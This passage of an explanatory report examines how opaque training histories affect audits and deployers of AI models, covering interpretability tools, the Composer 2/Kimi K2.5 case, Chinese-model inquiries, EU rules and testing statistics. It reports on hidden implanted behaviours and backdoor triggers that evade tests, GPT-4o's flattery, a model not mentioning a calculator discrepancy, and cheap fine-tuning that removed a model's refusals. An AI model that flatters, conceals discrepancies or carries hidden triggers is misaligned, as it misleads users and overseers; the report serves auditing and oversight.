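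Student models may be harder to interpret because they learn from a teacher's ordinary responses. Fine-tuning data written to implant a behaviour often has an unnatural style, and the tools might be detecting that style. Szablewski and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, and they did not identify which properties of the data made a difference.

A high score on one set of model organisms is weak evidence that a tool will work on a commercial model. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing tools on models made in many different ways, including student models, and choosing models that show the behaviour equally often. AuditBench varied the training methods but did not match how often the models showed the behaviour, so some of the differences it found could come from how strong the behaviours were.

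The Lottery experiments used models with 1 billion weights, which may be too small for behaviours such as deliberate deception. The researchers also altered only one stage of the original training. They expect behaviours that arise earlier in training to be even harder to detect, but they haven't tested this.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, the team announced that it was now concentrating on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Complete explanations have proved difficult. Tools that translate activations into text have been more practical, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but the team doesn't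 consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Lindsey gives two reasons the work has become urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it. Anthropic also needs to find the causes of actual misbehaviour, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

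Some researchers are more optimistic about complete explanations. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers can understand most individual neurons directly, even in models with trillions of weights, and that the field misread early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, sparse autoencoders may be unnecessary, but an auditor would still have to work out which neurons to examine and how they combine to produce a behaviour.

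### What inspection adds, and what it still needs

Inspecting a model can reveal things that its training data doesn't. One of Minder and colleagues' 33 models had learned to prefer cats from lists of numbers, through subliminal learning. The activation differences pointed to words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Inspection also provides evidence about the particular model under study, which matters because the same training recipe can produce models that behave differently.

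Examining the finished model can sometimes explain a response without reference to training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The translations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. A separate method that traces how features affect the output supported this account.

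To prevent a behaviour in the next model, though, a developer usually needs to know what caused it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation where the model answered in Russian, the translations referred to Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious hint of that language. This led the team to suspect that some fine-tuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which confirmed the suspicion and showed what needed correcting. An outsider with only the weights could have formed the same suspicion but could not have checked it against the data.

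This is also some of the best evidence that translation works on a behaviour nobody implanted for a test. However, the team examined only five conversations, and an unexpected change of language is easy to notice. A hidden trigger would be harder to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put its trigger into words, even when other methods can detect it in the activations. A record of the poisoned documents would give an auditor the exact phrase to test.

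An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a model needs to know how it was trained to interpret that result. In the Lottery experiments, activation oracles identified about 41% of behaviours after direct training but only about 6% in student models whose teachers were trained on preference pairs. A clean result means much less for the second kind of model, and an auditor who doesn't know the training method can't tell which rate applies. The strongest results in those experiments also generally required the model's predecessor, which is part of the training history.

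Compute also limits inspection. Training a translator for an open model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The translator generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so translating every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Customers of closed models normally can't see the activations and have to rely on the responses. In AuditBench, methods that worked only with responses were the most successful, but even the best of them missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of audits.

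## What does an opaque training history mean for organisations that use the model?

An organisation that deploys someone else's model must deal with the results of training it never saw. This is harder when several companies handle the model in turn, because each may train it further and pass on only part of what it knows about the model's training.

### From Moonshot to a Cursor customer

In March 2026 the American company Anysphere released Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor. Co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that the company had trained it only on code. Two days later, The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reported that Anysphere had started from Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time.

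Sanger may have described Anysphere's own training accurately. But Kimi K2.5 is a general-purpose model, so a customer who thought he was describing the whole training pipeline would have been wrong.

Customers learned about the base model because other people noticed it. The Decoder credits Moonshot employees, while eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi. A Cursor executive then said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model. That share is a poor guide to how much the base affects the model's behaviour, since even a short fine-tune can change a model a great deal, and traces of pre-training can remain after a long one.

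Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Anysphere used Kimi K2.5 through a third company, Fireworks, which hosts models and provides systems for further training. Anysphere later published its recipe for Composer 2 and used it again for Composer 2.5, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the added pre-training and fine-tuning data as undisclosed.

Each company in such a chain knows its own work, and only what the others tell it about theirs.

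| Role | What it knows about training | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer (Moonshot) | Its own data, settings and rewards, as far as it recorded them | Any of its stages, by retraining |
| Company that fine-tunes (Anysphere) | Its own added training, and what the base developer discloses | Its own stages. It can train over a fault in the base but not remove the cause |
| Software vendor (Anysphere again, but often a separate company) | What the fine-tuning company discloses | Prompts, filters and the choice of model |
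| Deployer (a Cursor customer) | What the vendor discloses | How its staff use the product, and whether they keep it |

Suppose a bank's programmers use Composer 2 and it writes a flaw into the payment system. Customers who lose money will complain to the bank. The bank may have a claim against Anysphere under their contract. But if the fault comes from the base model, Anysphere needs Moonshot to correct it at source, and the bank has no contract with Moonshot.

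Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to have the deployer explain certain high-stakes decisions. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender could therefore explain a refusal by pointing to an applicant's debts without knowing anything about the model's training. It would need to know much more to explain why the model treats one group of applicants worse than another.

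### Faults the deployer can't fix at source

When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, Anthropic searched its fine-tuning data and found mismatched examples to correct. A deployer that saw the same fault could have told the model to answer in English or checked the language of each response, but it could not have removed the examples.

A fault in a model is harder to fix when nobody knows what triggers it. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that about 19% of the code it requested from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had serious vulnerabilities. The figure rose to about 27% when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location has no bearing on how to write secure code.

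CrowdStrike couldn't establish the cause, but suggested it might be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's positions, similar to the emergent misalignment that follows some narrow fine-tuning. A deployer could remove place names from its prompts but wouldn't know which other words to remove.

If patches fail, the deployer can replace the model. The delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The difficulty of replacing a model therefore depends heavily on how a company has built its software around it.

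### Updates and substitutions

A hosted model may suddenly start to behave differently for a company that uses it. For example, the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering reached users in about a day.

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that would run without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person would barely notice the marks, but they would break software that runs the answers automatically. An update can therefore break a deployer's product even if the model is no worse at the task.

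Many companies host downloadable models, and customers rarely check what they get, so a host could substitute a different model. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave a measurably different pattern of responses from the weights Meta had published. This does not prove that any host swapped the model deliberately, because storing the weights with fewer digits to save money, or using different software settings, can also change the responses.

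The researchers could detect the differences because they had Meta's weights to compare against. Customers of a closed model have no such reference, so they can compare today's responses with last month's but not with what the developer meant to provide.

### Inherited copyright, privacy and bias problems

Researchers have recovered almost an entire Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B. A company that builds a product on this model can block responses that match books it knows about, but without the training data it can't list everything the model might have memorised.

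Privacy law can require an organisation to investigate how a model was trained, even when it cannot see the training history. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, said that a company deploying another developer's model should assess whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully to build it. For most commercial models, the company can do little more than read the public summary and ask the developer.

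A filter that looks neutral can introduce bias. The word list used to clean C4, the web collection discussed earlier, removed documents in African American English far more often than those in white American English. A model trained on C4 might serve speakers of African American English worse. A deployer could test for this without knowing about the filter, but might not think to do so unless the filter was documented.

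### The House report on Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House of Representatives committees reported on American companies' use of Chinese models, after a seven-month inquiry that included documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. According to their report, a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products, "each carrying the original model's training and behavior" (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026).

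The inquiry found that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models.

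Such use is hard to track because the developer sends no invoice. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. They therefore have no supplier to ask about the training data or hold to a promise about it.

The report also gives a reason to distrust safety tests of a base model once another company has changed it. The newest downloadable model from the Chinese developer Zhipu refused about 95% of the requests in one assessment. Further work, estimated to cost $4,400, reduced the refusal rate to between 3% and 6%. A vendor that quotes the original developer's safety results may therefore be describing a different model from the one it supplies.

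Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had answered the inquiry in May. Lung reports in *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models* that Chesky said Chinese companies have no access to Airbnb's data and that critics misunderstand the technology. He has a good case on the flow of data. The committees themselves accept, as IANS reports, that hosting the models on American servers makes it much less likely that user data will reach China. But Chesky's reply doesn't address how training shaped a model's behaviour, which hosting it on an American server doesn't change.

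Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued the same week that a model's origin should matter less if it is open source, because a community of users would notice anything wrong. Outsiders did notice which model Composer 2 was built on. But a model's weights are much harder to inspect than source code. A programmer can read a suspicious line of code, while a hidden trigger in a model may go unnoticed until someone types the phrase that activates it.

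Several Chinese experts called the inquiry a political effort to protect expensive American models and warned that it would raise costs for companies and consumers, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI*, 2026). American developers do stand to gain from the report's recommendations, which include federal support for models that compete with the Chinese ones, but that doesn't make the report's account of the missing information wrong.

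A model's country of origin is a poor guide to how much outsiders know about its training. When the Dublin group graded training summaries for transparency, Microsoft's Phi-4 did slightly worse than DeepSeek-V4. A company that replaces Qwen with a closed American model still won't know what the training contained, though the switch does change who controlled the training, which matters if the company fears interference by a hostile government.

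Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a proposal, milder than a ban, to make American companies say publicly whether they use Chinese models. Such a rule would have helped Cursor's customers in March, but it would have given them only the name of the base model and none of its training data.

### What the EU requires developers to pass on

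Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build AI systems on them. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the documentation must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and let them meet their own duties under the Act. Developers can still protect their trade secrets.

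Annex XII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, lists the minimum contents. They begin with the tasks the model is for, the kinds of system it suits and its acceptable use rules. The annex also requires, where applicable, the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated it. It doesn't require the data mixture, the rewards or the results of failed runs.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must give the European Commission's AI Office technical documentation of the training process on request, including the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the developer designed the model to optimise. This kind of record would have helped someone investigate GPT-4o's flattery, but the Act doesn't entitle business customers to it.

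The duty has two large gaps for the companies in this chapter's examples. It covers businesses that build a model into an AI system, so a company that buys and uses the finished software isn't entitled to the documents. It also exempts models released under a free and open-source licence if their weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk. A company that downloads an exempt model may receive only the public summary of training content, which is still required, and whatever else the developer chooses to publish.

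The exemption may apply to fewer models over time. The House committees report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and a licence with that condition may not count as free and open-source.

A company that fine-tunes a model heavily can take on a developer's duties. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the added training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, Anysphere used about three times as much as Moonshot had, far above that threshold. But the duties cover only the added training, so they don't give the company any more information about the base model. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) explains that California's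 training-data law also applies to companies that fine-tune or substantially modify models.

A company that builds on a model and doesn't get the model's documentation can complain to the AI Office. In *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the European Commission asks complainants to show that they qualify, give reasons and preferably attach evidence. Complaints can't be anonymous, which may deter a small company that depends on the model's developer, though the Commission handles them confidentially.

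The channel deals with breaches of the Act's rules for general-purpose models. A vendor could use it to report missing documentation, but not just to get an unexplained fault repaired. If the AI Office takes up a case, it can evaluate the model, restrict its sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Enforcement began only in August 2026, so it is too early to say whether complaints will get companies better documents.

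### Bank guidance that leaves out chatbots

American banks have had guidance on models they don't fully understand since 2011, long before most of them used language models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

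In the guidance, the regulators recognise that a vendor may withhold a model's code, data or method. The bank should still try to understand the design and development data, test the model before using it, compare its predictions with what later happens, and keep monitoring its performance. It should also record and justify any changes it makes to suit its own business. The regulators accept that, for some models, comparison with other models may be more practical than a review of their underlying theory.

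A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a vendor's statistical model for predicting loan defaults, whose makers might be able to list every input, but not the language model that drafts the loan officer's report. Regulators still expect banks to use their general risk management to decide how to control tools the guidance doesn't cover.

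American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the agencies for leaving banks to deal with these systems on their own. It also cites a finding that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave large gaps in cover. KPMG notes that the agencies intended to ask the public for information on generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

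The guidance tells banks to consider the risk from all their models together, including their reliance on the same data or assumptions. That advice still applies well to language models. Suppose a bank buys two products so that one can check the other, and each misses a certain kind of fraud 1% of the time. If the misses are independent, both products will miss the same case once in 10,000 cases. If both vendors built on the same base model and the misses come from that model, both products could miss as many as one case in 100. The bank can't tell which figure is closer unless the vendors say which base model they used.

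### What a buyer can do

The simplest protection against unwanted updates is to use a fixed version. A company that downloads the weights can keep them indefinitely, even if the developer later changes its terms. A company that uses a hosted model can ask for a dated version, but it has to trust the host to serve that version and may have to switch to another when the host retires it. Staying on one version keeps earlier test results applicable, but it also keeps every fault in the model, including those the developer has since corrected in newer versions.

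Regression tests show whether a new version of a model still does what the old one did. A company saves prompts from its own work, runs them on both versions and compares the results. Detecting small changes takes many prompts. If the old version fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 2%, a test with 50 prompts would probably miss the difference. The company would need about 2,300 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

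Contracts can fill some of the gaps in the law. A buyer can ask for notice before an update, continued access to the old version, the name of every base model, and compensation if someone sues over copyright. But a contract can't make a vendor disclose information it doesn't have. Anysphere could have promised to disclose that it used Kimi K2.5, but it could hardly have guaranteed what was in Moonshot's training data.

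The House committees also recommend both a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. A useful list would name the base model and its exact version, the fine-tuning datasets, and any other models that generated training examples. If researchers found a fault in Kimi K2.5, a buyer could use these lists to find affected products quickly.

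The accuracy of an inventory depends on the companies that fill it in. Buyers who have the weights of both models can check a claimed base model with the lineage tests described earlier, but those tests won't detect a model that only supplied training examples. Even a correct inventory doesn't explain a behaviour by itself. To help explain the flattery in the Olmo case, it would have had to record which model wrote each response.

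Models with open data, such as Apertus and Olmo, let a deployer search the training text for its own confidential documents, check what the filters removed and run the attribution methods itself. No contract can provide these checks. However, these models still inherit material from less open ones, and the effects of their data remain hard to untangle. The most capable models do not have open data, so a buyer may have to give up some performance to get a training history it can inspect.

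### What 1,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a company tests a model on 1,000 prompts that represent its real use, and the model never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If a model's failure rate were about 0.3%, it would have a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this bound.

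| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate could be zero, but the tests can't show that. At a rate of 0.3%, an assistant that handles 80,000 exchanges a day, as Airbnb's does, would fail about 240 times a day. Whether this is acceptable depends on the type of failure. An awkward apology to a guest matters much less than sending someone's address to a stranger.

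The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble future use, and that the company recognises failures. Rewording one prompt 1,000 times does not give 1,000 independent tests. The bound applies only to the version tested, so it no longer holds if the host changes the model.

A hidden trigger violates the second assumption. If a secret phrase appears by chance in one in ten million prompts, 1,000 ordinary tests have a 0.01% chance of including it. An attacker who knows the phrase can use it every time, so a low average failure rate doesn't protect against this attack.

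### Can thorough testing replace knowledge of training?

xAI's argument, in its lawsuit against California, that customers can rely on test results has considerable merit. Two runs of the same recipe can produce models with different weaknesses, so testing the model it uses might show a deployer that model's weaknesses, while even a perfect description of the recipe would not. Full records are also hard to interpret. The Apertus team had complete records of its training and still blamed the wrong stage for a fall in mathematical ability. A hospital or bank with far less expertise would probably gain more from a month of testing the model on its own cases than from a month of studying the developer's files.

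The House committees take the other side, warning that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The warning applies to models from any country. OpenAI's launch tests missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update, and a buyer who can't see a model's training data can't rule out that the data included benchmark questions.

Knowing a model's history also helps testers choose what to test. CrowdStrike tried politically sensitive words on DeepSeek-R1 because it knew that a Chinese company had trained the model. This report has no evidence that Composer 2 has the fault CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1, but a Cursor customer testing the model in March 2026 would have had no reason to try those words, because Anysphere had not mentioned Moonshot.

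Testing is therefore a reasonable substitute for training records when failures are fairly common and easy to recognise and correct. It is a poor substitute when a single failure could do serious harm, when someone might have planted the behaviour, or when the deployer needs to remove the cause of the behaviour, not just suppress it. Records alone won't rule out a rare failure either. The bank guidance recommends limiting a model's use when a bank has to start using it before validation is complete. A deployer can also limit its use of a model whose training history it will never see, for instance by letting the model draft payments but not send them.
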